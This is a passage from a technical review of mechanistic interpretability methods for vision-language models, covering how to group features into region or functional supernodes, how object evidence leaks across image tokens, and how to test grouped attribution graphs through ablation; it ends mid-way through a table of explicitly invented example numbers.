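Grouping features across layers can also mix different mechanisms. Yang and colleagues found fine-grained visual patterns, including digits and textures, in Gemma's early layers, and features for objects and concepts in later ones. Features that combine visual content with the meaning of a word appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. A dog node that spans all the layers therefore contains the fur texture, the concept of a dog and every step between them. This hides the edge from fur to "dog", which is probably what the analyst wanted to study. The boundary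 at layer 20 is approximate. In an image of a sum, Yang and colleagues found a feature for numbers from 0 to 5 in the lower layers, and they think that visual and semantic content may combine earlier for simple things like numerals.

A background node is the least coherent group, since its members share only the fact that the segmenter found no object there. Functional methods also have a leftover group. Patel and colleagues leave weak features ungrouped, along with grammatical and structural features that aren't central to the prompt. An edge from either leftover group has no clear interpretation.

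### Six fingers and the answer "five"

Yang and colleagues gave Gemma a picture of a six-fingered hand and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", and the model answered 5. In their main text, they attribute this to competition between features, in which hand-related features strongly activate the circuit for "five" while visual features for the digit 6 fall towards the level of unrelated numbers.

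The supplement gives a slightly different account. Yang and colleagues could not find any feature for six, or for six objects, in the attribution graph, and the logit for "6" was no higher than for 7 or 1. They did find a direct route from the image tokens through features for the number 5 to the answer. This route seems to start from a visual feature that represents both the look of a hand and the number five. The upper layers also had features for the number 2, which the researchers tentatively attribute to hands coming in pairs.

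The model seems to associate hands with five instead of counting fingers. It has features that can represent a count, since the picture of a sum activated one that responds to objects in groups of three. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that the vision encoder failed to pass on a clear signal for six, although they allow that the language model may have received the signal and did not use it. They describe no intervention on this case, so the explanation rests on their reading of the graph.

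Yang and colleagues' finding shows what an object-level supernode for the hand would conceal, although they did not draw one. The graph would have one hand node with a strong edge to "5", and a reader would probably conclude that the model miscounted the fingers. But the same edge would also fit a model that never counted, and the node would hide the features for 2.

The hand node would also make it impossible to tell the paper's two accounts apart. If evidence for six reaches the language model and something cancels it, the hand's features might contribute +4 and −4 to "6". If the evidence never arrives, they contribute nothing. The merged edge from the hand to "6" is 0 in both cases, although the first points to a fault in the language model and the second to a fault in the encoder.

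Even the detailed graph doesn't show for certain that the "six" feature is missing. The software traces influence back from enough likely next tokens to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. If "5" covers that much alone, the graph has no output node for "6", and the software records no influence for a feature that affects only "6". It would be better to look for the feature in a graph traced from the logit for "6", or to search all the active features.

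Dividing the hand into six finger regions would not help much. The count of six is a property of the whole set of fingers, so no single finger contains it. If some token carried the count, it would be grouped with one finger only because of its position.

### Pictures, printed words and both

Printed text gives a model a second way to recognise something. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, compared this route with recognition from pictures. Metonymy means using one thing to stand for a related one, such as fire for anger, and the researchers wanted to know how image encoders get from an icon of a flaming face to the word "angry". They trained transcoders for CLIP and for DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, and traced a separate circuit for each icon. For CLIP, the circuits had these sizes, with 1,000 icons in each row:

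| Evidence in the icon | Mean nodes | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture without the target word | 148.8 | 126 | 16–603 |
| Mainly the printed word | 161.7 | 138 | 19–625 |
| Both | 176.1 | 148 | 28–643 |

Icons with both kinds of evidence have the largest circuits, but the differences between rows are small compared with the variation within each row (a standard deviation of about 100 nodes). The researchers also chose the 100 concepts for each row separately, so some of the difference between rows may come from the concepts.

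The sizes suggest that the two routes are not simply added together. An icon with both a picture and a word needs 176 nodes, but it would need about 310 if the picture and the word used entirely different features and each used as many as it does alone. Either the routes share most of their nodes or one partly displaces the other, and we can't tell which from averages.

The paths differ more clearly in content than in size. Ding and colleagues labelled features as perceptual, such as colours and shapes, or as relating to objects, abstract ideas or text. For pictures, many paths stay perceptual throughout or run through objects. For printed words, CLIP has distinct paths that begin with perceptual features such as black strokes and end with features for fonts and letters. These paths are much weaker in DINOv2, as the researchers expected, because it learned from images without captions. A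 name tag on a dog could therefore add a second mechanism to the dog's region in CLIP but hardly matter in DINOv2.

To test the circuits causally, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on CLIP's strongest paths. At the highest noise level, the negative log-likelihood of the correct word rose by between 1.45 and 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. A rise of 3.40 makes the word about 30 times less likely. Adding the same noise to equally many features outside the circuit raised the negative log-likelihood by less than 0.006. This is good evidence that the circuits matter. But the researchers chose features by path strength, not type, so the test doesn't show that the reading route can be switched off while leaving the pictorial one intact.

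Their graphs also can't show where in the image the evidence is, because they average each feature's activation over all patches. An icon for "news" may contain the word, a microphone and a globe, and a feature that responds to two of them is still one node. The tracing follows only positive edges, so the circuit omits any evidence in the icon against "news". Icons are also much simpler than photographs, and CLIP and DINOv2 are image encoders, not full vision-language models.

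The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B provides a closer example of a mixed region. Ding and colleagues asked it to choose the best deal among three sizes of a product. It calculated the price per gram and chose the large size, at about $0.70 against $0.80 for the medium. When they added a "BEST PRICE" badge to the medium size, the model skipped the calculation and chose the medium. This is a single synthetic example without a traced circuit, but one node for the medium option would combine the price and the badge, which support different answers.

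### Grouping by role

A functional supernode avoids some of these mixtures because its members have to play a similar role. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a text feature that was most active on words like "is", "the" and "as", which had only one thing in common: the word "capital" came next. The feature promotes "capital", which can't be inferred from its position alone. Patel and colleagues separate features that represent a concept from features that promote saying its name. In the six-finger graph, this rule would put the visual hand feature, the features for 5 and the features that promote saying a number into three groups, so a reader could see the association between hands and five.

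*ADAG* turns "similar role" into a formula. Each feature gets an input profile, which lists how much each input token contributes to its activation, and an output profile, which lists how much it contributes to each likely answer. For two features, let A be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and C that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

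S = 2AC / (A + C)

averaged over the prompts in which both features appear. The harmonic mean is zero whenever A or C is zero. Two features that read the same words but push opposite answers might have A = 0.9 and C = 0, so S = 0, whereas an ordinary mean would give 0.45 and might put them together.

On prompts about state capitals, *ADAG* measures the share of pairs within a group that have opposite effects on every answer considered. This share was 0.1 per cent with 16 groups and zero with 64, compared with 10 to 22 per cent for standard clustering methods on the same profiles. The low share depends on a normalising step in the clustering as well as on the formula. Without that step, it rose to 11.7 per cent with 64 groups.

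The borders between functional groups are also less clear than this success suggests. *ADAG* reports a silhouette score, which compares how close features are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means clear separation and 0 means overlap. The main version scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand, so a functional group is partly the analyst's choice, just as a region is.

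The main problem with ignoring position is that the graph no longer shows which properties belong to which object. In a photograph of a brown dog and a black dog, the graph would have nodes for "brown", "black" and "dog", but no record of which dog is brown. Yet answering a question about the dog on the left depends on that link.

Spatial information can be hard to recover from visual features that cover a whole image. Yao and colleagues tested two sets of such features, learned with other researchers' methods by matching whole images to whole texts. Using these features to reconstruct a vision-language model's activations at each position raised the model's prediction loss from 1.85 to 9.46 with one set and to 12.69 with the other. Features trained position by position raised it only to 2.03.

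*ADAG*'s input profiles suggest a way to preserve location when grouping by function. For an image, an analyst could record how much each region, rather than each word, contributes to a feature. A brown feature would then get most of its input from the dog when it is active on the dog's tokens, and from the sofa when it is active on the sofa's tokens. With A close to zero, the two instances would stay in separate groups even though both promote "brown". This works only if the image tokens still carry mainly information from their own regions.

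### How many nodes does each scheme leave?

A graph for a picture of a brown dog on a brown sofa might have four layers. The dog and the sofa cover 20 tokens each, and a name tag covers 5 of the dog's tokens. In every layer, two near-duplicate features for brown are active on all 40 tokens, two for dogs on the dog's 20, two for sofas on the sofa's 20, and two for letters on the tag's 5. That makes 170 nodes per layer, or 680 in total. The table also gives the maximum number of nodes each scheme could leave for an image in Gemma 3 4B, assuming 12 regions and 25 functions.

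| Scheme | Nodes in the example | Maximum for Gemma 3 4B | What the graph no longer separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 680 | 417,792 | – |
| Region | 8 | 408 | Properties of one object |
| Function | 16 | 850 | Objects with the same property |
| Region and function | 20 | 10,200 | Parts of one object |
| Region in early layers, function in late ones | 12 | 590 | Properties early, objects late |
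| Region, with one node opened by function | 10 | 432 | Properties in the closed nodes |

All the schemes keep layers separate. For Gemma, the fifth row groups the first 20 layers by region and the last 14 by function.

Grouping by both region and function gives far fewer nodes in the example than the maximum, because most combinations are empty. The sofa, for instance, has no letters or dog features. Photographs with many objects probably have many empty combinations too. Yao and colleagues already compute region sums in this form, with one score for each feature in each region. Those scores estimate how strongly a training example influences an answer. They are not the edges of a circuit graph, but an analyst could sum edges in the same way and then sum again over features with the same function. The main drawback is that the graph needs both a partition and reliable feature labels, so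 mistakes in either affect the nodes.

If the grouping changes with depth so that late layers are grouped only by function, the graph can merge contributions from separate objects. For example, if two dogs both feed one "brown" node in layer 21, their contributions can't be separated in any later layer. Yang and colleagues' observation about layer 20 is the reason to consider this change, but it concerns what late features represent and doesn't show that their position stops mattering. A feature that joins the look of a dog with the word "dog" can still be active on one dog and not the other. Grouping the late layers by both region and function would keep the two dogs apart. In the example this takes 14 nodes instead of 12, but for Gemma the maximum rises from 590 to 4,440.

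Expandable nodes give the smallest graph that still lets the reader recover the detail, provided the software stores the contributions by region and function. The reader still needs a way to decide which nodes to open. Large contributions with opposite signs are one reason to open a node, but they don't reveal the mixture in the first table, where every contribution is positive or zero. The software can detect that mixture by checking which features supply each outgoing edge. The colour features supply all of the edge to "brown" and none of the edge to "dog", so that node needs opening. If the same features supplied both edges in similar proportions, it could stay closed. It is safer to fix such a rule in advance, because a reader who keeps opening nodes in search of a familiar explanation will usually find one.

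### Training features to stay in a few regions

All of these schemes take the features as they are, but a single feature can respond to unrelated things. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) shows a feature for a park bench that is also active on grass. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, which is related to a transcoder but learns to reproduce a layer's activations from those same activations. Because the bench and the grass activate the same feature, grouping whole features cannot separate them. Splitting the feature by region can, but the label "bench" would still be wrong for the grass part.

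Liao and colleagues therefore changed the training so that each feature concentrates in few regions. Yao and colleagues adapted their objective for MOSAIC, the method that traces answers back to training examples. For a feature j and a region m of its attention-based partition, it calculates

e(j, m) = √( share of the tokens in m where j is active )

and adds the following penalty to the training loss for a picture with M regions:

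L = λ₁ Σ_j Σ_m e(j, m) + (λ₂ / M) Σ_j ( Σ_m e(j, m) )²

λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of the two terms. Suppose both are 1, and a feature is active on 16 tokens in a picture with four regions of 16 tokens each. If the feature fills one region, e is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. If it covers 4 tokens in each region, e is 0.5 in all four, so the penalty is 2 + 4/4 = 3. The square root also means that completing a partly filled region adds little to the penalty. The first token in a region raises e by 0.25, and the sixteenth raises it by only 0.03.

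As a side effect, the penalty can favour separate features for a property that objects share. If one feature for brown fills the dog's region and the sofa's, its penalty is 2 + 4/4 = 3. Two features, one for the brown dog and one for the brown sofa, have a penalty of 1.25 each, or 2.5 together. Training can therefore split a general feature into one for each object, as long as the features still reproduce the activations well. This suits a region graph, but a close match between features and regions is then partly a product of the training, and isn't evidence that the model itself handles each object's colour separately.

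Liao and colleagues report that the average overlap between features and coherent regions in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.516 to 0.594 (1 is perfect overlap). Overlap measures where features are active, not what they do. Yao and colleagues included a causal test on captioned photographs with the smaller model Qwen3-VL-2B. They ablated one feature on the patches where it was active and measured how much less likely its most closely associated word became. They expressed this drop as a share of the effect of removing all image features, then subtracted the share for a control feature active on a similar number of patches.

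| Training | Share of the picture a feature covers | Causal effect beyond the control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 0.312 | 0.048 |
| With the spatial penalty | 0.120 | 0.012 |
| With phrase alignment | 0.359 | 0.039 |
| Full method | 0.083 | 0.084 |

Phrase alignment trains the features so that a region and the phrase describing it activate the same ones. The spatial penalty alone made features much more compact, but their causal effect fell to a quarter. Ablating fewer patches naturally reduces the effect somewhat, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the full method has the smallest features and the largest effect. Compact features were causally more important only when training also tied them to words. Even then, a typical feature accounted for only about 8 percentage points more of the picture's effect on its word than the control did.

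Yao and colleagues could not run this test on their other model, Gemma 4 E2B, at the layer they used, because its upper layers reuse attention keys and values from earlier ones. In a broader test of that model with questions about photographs, ablating the 256 features with the highest influence scores changed 38.3 per cent of the answers, compared with 8.3 per cent for the 256 most active features. Both sets came from the same trained autoencoder, so the difference supports the influence scores but not the spatial penalty. These tests remove features one at a time or by rank across the whole picture, so they do not show whether the features in one region act as a unit.

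## When does an object's evidence lie outside its own patches?

An object-level supernode for a dog covers the information at the dog's tokens, but a model can also keep information about the dog elsewhere. The partition may have split the dog's patches between two nodes, so each holds only half of the evidence. Attention may have copied the evidence to background tokens, such as the lawn's, or to the words of the question. If the question is whether the dog is to the left of the cat, the evidence concerns both animals, so neither animal's region holds all of it.

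### One object in two nodes

When grid cells or superpixels split a dog across several nodes, an analyst can still add up the edges of those nodes. But ablating the nodes one at a time can be misleading. If the model can recognise the dog from either half, removing just one has little effect, and both nodes look unimportant.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports a clear case in InternVL-3.5 8B. This model receives a picture as both a small overview and a set of high-resolution tiles, so an object can have tokens in both. The researchers replaced the object's tokens with an average vector before the language model received them, and asked the model to list the objects in the picture or give the coordinates of a box around one of them.

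| Object tokens removed | Objects named (%) | Box score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| In the tiles | 76.7 | 62.9 |
| In the overview | 73.8 | 36.2 |
| In both | 33.2 | 11.3 |

The separate losses for naming are 6.6 and 9.5 points, or 16.1 together, but removing both sets of tokens costs 50.1. An interaction score measures this difference:

I = f(both) − f(only A) − f(only B) + f(neither)

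where f is the model's score with the stated pieces intact. For naming, I = 83.3 − 73.8 − 76.7 + 33.2 = −34.0. A negative value means that one piece can partly replace the other. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the two views complementary rather than redundant. That fits the boxes, where the overview matters far more than the tiles, but for naming the numbers look more like two copies of the same evidence.

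*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that image encoders, DINOv2 in particular, represent whether two patches belong to the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that this signal fades with distance. As two patches of one object get farther apart, the probability that a probe (a small classifier that reads the encoder's vectors) will link them falls roughly exponentially, then levels off above zero. Binding is therefore weaker in large objects. It also separates two dogs less reliably than a dog and a cat, and it groups parts with their wholes. Occlusion makes no difference once object size is held constant, so a lamp post in front of the dog shouldn't matter by itself.

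A partition based on an encoder's own features could therefore split one large dog and merge two small ones. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that it does not establish a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. A researcher has to ablate the two halves of a dog separately and together to find out whether the model needs both or whether either one is enough.

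### Leakage inside the image encoder

An attribution graph has edges for information about the dog that moves to the lawn's tokens inside the language model. The graph leaves out the encoder, so if the information moves there, part of the dog's contribution appears under "lawn".

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this kind of leakage between the parts of one object. They used photographs of birds with labels for the colour or shape of particular parts, and photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling". For each part, they averaged the encoder's vectors over the part's patches and trained a linear classifier to predict all the labels from this average. If a wing's vectors describe only the wing, they should be a poor guide to the beak. The measure is part specificity:

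PS = accuracy from the matching part − accuracy from the other parts

Accuracy here is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers average PS over all parts. A low value could occur even without leakage between parts, since a bird with a dark head often has dark wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared two ways of applying the same masks. In late masking, the encoder processes the whole image, and the mask then selects patches from its output. In early masking, the encoder blocks attention between parts in every layer, so no information can leak from one part to another.

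| Encoder | Birds, late mask | Birds, early mask | Faces, late mask | Faces, early mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masks, the wrong part is almost as informative as the right one. Aniraj and colleagues summarise the gain from early masking as about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but for birds it varies from 1.2 times for MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches, to 3.7 times for DINOv3. The gain is larger for faces in every encoder, probably because traits such as wearing a hat and smiling are only weakly correlated, and natural correlation between parts lowers the score. Training that encourages local features did not solve the problem.

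These figures concern parts of one object, which usually appear together. Leakage between separate objects, such as a dog and a sofa, may well be weaker. The figures also show only what information a new classifier can extract from the vectors, and a model's own decision might not depend on any of it.

### The isolation audit

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested whether decisions depend on leaked information. They studied image classifiers that explain themselves through regions, for instance by crediting a bird's species partly to its head and partly to its wing. Their isolation audit has these steps:

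1. Take a trained classifier and the regions it uses in its explanations.
2. Run each region through the encoder alone. The other patches are absent from the sequence, and only the encoder's extra tokens, which belong to no patch, stay with the region.
3. Combine the regions' evidence as usual and measure accuracy.
4. Retrain the last layers under the same isolation and measure accuracy again.

On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, six existing classifiers gave these results:

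| Classifier | Whole image (%) | Regions alone (%) | Regions alone, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu et al. | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

ProtoViT's accuracy drops almost to the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing. SOP loses little accuracy because it already encodes its groups of features separately.

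Isolation also gives the encoder inputs unlike anything in its training, which alone could lower accuracy. Retraining partly controls for this. PDiscoFormer recovers 29.2 of the 32.9 points it lost, so its regions contain nearly enough evidence to identify the birds, even though the original classifier could not do so from isolated regions. However, retraining can also improve a classifier for unrelated reasons. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer rose from 50.6 per cent with whole images to 84.7 per cent with isolated regions after retraining. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT the larger parts from their own method, it reached 44.8 per cent on CUB without leakage. This is still far below 82.5 per cent, but it suggests that much of the fall to 0.7 per cent came from the regions ProtoViT normally uses.

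The researchers also measured leakage by changing pixels. Let e_n(x) be the evidence that the classifier credits to region n in picture x. Let x_n be the picture with every other region removed, and x_−n the picture with only region n removed. The two measures are

cross-part conflation = Σ_n |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

retained evidence = Σ_n |e_n(x_−n)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

Suppose a classifier gives a bird's head a score of 6 and its wing a score of 4. With everything else removed, the head alone scores 5 and the wing alone scores 2. The scores change by 1 and 2, so conflation is (1 + 2)/10, or 30 per cent. If the head's location still scores 4 after the head is removed, and the wing's location still scores 3 after the wing is removed, retained evidence is (4 + 3)/10, or 70 per cent.

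Tomczyk and colleagues calculated both quantities on 200 CUB pictures, filling the removed pixels with the mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. For the five classifiers other than SOP, removing the other parts changed 8 to 52 per cent of a part's evidence, and 62 to 108 per cent remained after removing the part itself. A value above 100 per cent means that the part's location received more evidence without the part than with it.

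Leakage is only one source of retained evidence. The researchers' leak-free model still retained 6 per cent of the evidence with the mean colour and 19 per cent with blur, since a blurred wing still looks a little like a wing. ProtoViT combines low conflation (9 to 11 per cent) with high retention (77 to 88 per cent), so its scores change little whichever region is removed. Its regions may contain copies of the same evidence, or part of the score may hardly depend on the image. The best evidence that attention is responsible comes from the researchers' model, which, with the same parts and full attention, retained 86 per cent with the mean colour, compared with 6 per cent under isolation.

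### Isolated parts with pair edges

That model, IsoPartFormer, divides an object into six parts without human annotation and encodes each part from its own patches only. Some evidence needs two parts at once, such as the contrast between a pale head and a dark wing. For each of the 15 pairs, the model therefore passes the intermediate vectors of both parts through its last layers together, which gives a pair edge. The score for class c is the sum

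z_c = Σ_k z_c(k) + Σ_(u,v) z_c(u,v)

where k runs over the parts and (u,v) over the pairs. Evidence that arises only from the combination goes to the pair, and the terms for the single parts stay the same.

This lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model with full attention. On CUB, the accuracy of the larger of the two versions falls from 92.6 to 91.9 per cent. In a version without fine-tuning, adding the pair edges raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of pictures where single parts were most ambiguous. The credited contributions also predict the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94, while no competing method exceeded 0.34. When the researchers pasted in a part from another species, that part's term pointed to the new species in 57 to 80 per cent of cases in the fine-grained datasets,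 and the terms for the other parts hardly changed.

IsoPartFormer's graph resembles a circuit graph of regions, but its pair edges have no direction. An edge between head and wing represents joint evidence for a class, not how one part influences the other inside the model. Its guarantee also depends on a new architecture, so it doesn't help an analyst explain an existing model such as Gemma. Nobody seems to have run the isolation audit on a full vision-language model, where the leak could differ in size because the model has to describe whole scenes as well as name objects.

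### Object tokens at the entrance to the language model

Experiments on vision-language models give a more favourable picture of object masks. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced groups of image tokens in LLaVA models with an average token. Replacing an object's tokens damaged recognition more than replacing a similar number of random tokens or of tokens chosen by their gradients. Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the test with larger and smaller masks, and LLaVA-1.5 7B gave these results:

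| Tokens replaced | Share of all image tokens (%) | Objects named (%) | Box score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.1 | 35.3 |
| Object without its outermost layer of tokens | 3 | 55.3 | 31.7 |
| Whole object | 8 | 19.4 | 5.9 |
| Object plus a margin of one token | 14 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| Random tokens | 8 | 56.6 | 35.1 |
| Random tokens | 16 | 56.4 | 33.7 |
| Register tokens | 1 | 59.5 | 35.1 |

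Most of the evidence is near the object, but the model could name almost as many objects when only the outermost layer of tokens remained. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count every token that overlaps the object by at least one pixel, whereas the half-cell rule would assign many of these border tokens to other regions. An analyst who uses the half-cell rule to ablate a dog may therefore leave enough border tokens for the model to recognise it, and wrongly conclude that the dog hardly mattered.

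Replacing the margin outside the object along with the object itself lowers the naming score by another 8 points, far more than replacing a random 16 per cent of tokens does. Even without any of the object's tokens, the three models in the study kept between a third and a half of their naming score, but only about a sixth of their box score. The study used only objects that the models missed after software erased them from the picture, so guesses based on the scene are unlikely to explain all of this. The encoder has probably copied some of the object's identity to tokens outside the outline.

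Register tokens are an obvious place to look for such copies. These are image tokens with unusually long vectors, and researchers have suggested that they store information about the picture as a whole. Replacing them made almost no difference in any of the three models. This suggests that they matter little for naming and locating objects, but they might matter more for questions about a whole scene, and other tokens could hold the same information.

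Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within the object's outline. Naming hardly changed in any model, which suggests that the order of tokens in an object-level supernode matters little for identifying the object. The box score also hardly changed in LLaVA-1.5 7B, but it fell from 72.6 to 37.7 in InternVL, so the arrangement of tokens within an object can matter for locating it.

### From the picture to the question

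In the language model, information can also move from image tokens to text tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues traced this movement in LLaVA models in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). They used attention knockout to block the question's tokens from attending to the image tokens in windows of nine layers, then measured how much less likely the correct answer became.

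In LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers, Zhang and colleagues found that blocking windows centred on the first few layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60 per cent on average. Blocking windows around layer 10 lowered it by about 21 per cent for four of the six question types, and by less for questions that compare two objects or ask whether certain objects exist. Patches outside the bounding boxes of the relevant objects accounted for most of the first drop, and patches inside them for most of the second. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive a general impression of the picture and then details of the objects.

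The order is plausible, but the first drop doesn't show that evidence about the dog lies in the background. Usually many more patches are outside the boxes than inside, so blocking the outside patches is a larger disturbance. The layer numbers are also approximate because the windows overlap.

A more basic weakness of knockout is that a model can switch to another route when one is closed. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the route a model normally takes, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They chose two pictures with different answers to the same question. While Qwen3-VL-4B processed the first picture, they replaced the activations of the question's tokens in every layer with those from its run on the second. If the model then gives the second picture's answer, it must be reading the answer from the question's tokens.

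| Question | Answers that followed the question's tokens, simple shapes (%) | The same for photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| How does one object lie relative to another? | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Where in the picture is the object? | 0.0 | 89.9 |

When the model names an object, the object's identity moves directly from the image tokens to the last token of the prompt. Information about spatial relations first moves to the question's tokens, and after that, patching the image tokens has no effect. The route for locating an object depends on the kind of picture. Including a list of possible answers in the prompt shifted part of the naming task to the route through the text tokens.

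When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image, the model could still name the objects, although patching had shown that it normally reads them directly from the image. The question's tokens also hold a copy of the object information. When the picture was pure noise but the text activations came from the original photograph, the model named the object correctly in 82 per cent of cases. This redundancy helps explain why earlier knockout studies disagreed about the route the information usually takes. A small effect after ablation therefore doesn't prove that a region was unimportant.

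The patching experiments moved all image tokens at once, so they can't show whether a dog's identity stays at the dog's own tokens in late layers. The LLaVA results also may not apply to Gemma 3. LLaVA's image tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so information about the dog has fewer ways to spread than in Gemma 3.

### Evidence between two objects

Even without leakage, some evidence cannot be assigned to a single object. Suppose the logit for "left" is 6 when the dog and the cat are both visible, 1 when only one of them is, and 0 when neither is. The interaction score is then 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4. Ablating either animal alone lowers the logit by 5, so the separate effects add up to 10, although ablating both lowers it by only 6. The positive interaction belongs to the pair, as in IsoPartFormer's edges, and there is no correct way to divide it between two region nodes.

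A vision-language model may also store the relation at tokens that belong to neither object. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, used pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square next to a given one. They trained probes to tell from a square's tokens whether it came first, second or third. When they applied the same probes to the background, they found strips of tokens that carried the position of the nearest square.

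To test whether the model uses these strips, the researchers replaced the tokens of a red square on the left with those of a red square from the right of another picture, and did the reverse for a blue square on the right. This kept the colours in place and changed only the information about order. Replacing the squares' tokens alone didn't reliably change the answer. When the researchers also replaced the background strips, the model chose the square on the wrong side. The result was the same in all five models they tested, including Gemma 3 4B.

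In a region graph with accurate masks, these strips would be part of the background node. A strong edge from the background to "red" could then carry the position information the model needs to choose the right square, even though the edge might look like an error. Ablating the red square's node would remove the colour but leave some of the position information intact.

Information about order can also come from the objects' own tokens. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's order information, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. The language model then encoded the order itself in its middle layers, this time at the squares' tokens. In photographs, strengthening the encoder's order signal across all image tokens corrected 40 per cent of Gemma's errors on questions about spatial relations, compared with 10 per cent for random directions. The researchers chose the strength separately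 for each picture, which inflates both figures, but they report that the gains persist when they choose it on separate data.

Information about the relation can then move to the text tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode an object's location in "spatial IDs" attached to the word for that object. This agrees with Salazar and colleagues' finding that questions about relations depend on the text tokens. When a model answers "Is the dog to the left of the cat?", the evidence may therefore already be at the words "dog" and "cat".

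### Object masks at late layers

The later an analyst applies an object mask, the less its outline indicates where the information inside it came from. In an image of a dog and a sofa, keeping only the dog's tokens at the end of the image encoder also keeps information they took in from the sofa, while deleting them leaves information that other tokens received from the dog.

A mask applied inside the language model can also come at too late a layer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the attention heads with the largest causal effects on naming and locating objects were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Blocking attention to the object in LLaVA's later layers made little difference. In the Qwen2-VL-7B experiments of Cui and colleagues, exchanging the strips had an effect until about layer 24 and none in the last few layers. An analyst who ablates the dog's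 patches after these layers may find no effect even if the answer depended entirely on the dog.

The right layer for the mask therefore depends on both the model and the question. When Qwen3-VL-4B names objects in response to an open question, it still uses the image tokens in late layers, so a late mask can be informative. For spatial relations, the mask must be applied before the information reaches the text. A region graph for such a question also needs separate nodes for the words "dog" and "cat", because a single text node would merge the evidence about the two animals again.

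A late node is best labelled by its position and layer, such as "dog tokens, layer 20". Calling it "evidence from the dog" is a claim about where the information came from, and to test that claim a researcher has to change the dog's pixels and rerun the encoder.

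## How can a grouped graph be tested?

A grouped graph implies a prediction for each of its regions, which a researcher can test by removing the region. If the dog node contributes 5 to the score of an answer, removing the dog should lower that score by about 5. One successful check isn't enough, because the graph can be right about the whole dog but wrong about its parts, its outline or the information it contains.

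### Six tests and the failures they detect

Researchers have used tests like the following on region scores, text circuits and image classifiers, but nobody seems to have run all of them on a region graph of a vision-language model. The tests should use the original model, because tests on a replacement model can't reveal errors that the transcoders introduce.

1. Ablate each group as a whole and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. A large gap means that the group's total is wrong, for example because removing the region changes attention weights that the graph holds fixed.
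2. Ablate the members one at a time and compare the sum of their effects with the effect of the group. A gap means that the members can replace one another or depend on one another.
3. Repeat the group ablation with the same outline moved elsewhere, and with random regions of the same size. If these do as much damage, the effect comes from the size of the hole and not from the object.
4. Swap the object between two pictures that match in every other respect. This detects a node that doesn't carry the property in its label, and information about the object that sits outside its outline.
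5. Split every group and repeat the analysis. A conclusion that changes depended on where the borders lay, or on a group that mixed opposing mechanisms.
6. Expand the groups in the circuit into their original nodes and edges, ablate everything else, and measure faithfulness as the circuit grows. A low value means that the circuit lacks something the model uses.

The effect predicted from the graph has to be calculated for the ablation method used. A summed edge gives the direct effect of reducing the group's contributions to zero, but many methods only reduce them partially. Take the earlier fur feature with activation 3, a weight of 0.4 and an edge of 1.2. If blurring the dog leaves the activation at 1, the expected change is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A researcher who expected 1.2 would mistake the incomplete ablation for an error in the graph.

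### An example with invented numbers

Suppose Gemma 3 names the animal in a photograph of a dog on a lead, standing on a lawn. The score is the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat". It is 8 for the photograph and 0 when the researcher replaces all 256 image tokens with an average token. The partition has 16 regions, and three of them give these invented results:

| Region | Tokens | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Sum of drops for single tokens |
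|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Lead | 6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Lawn | 100 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

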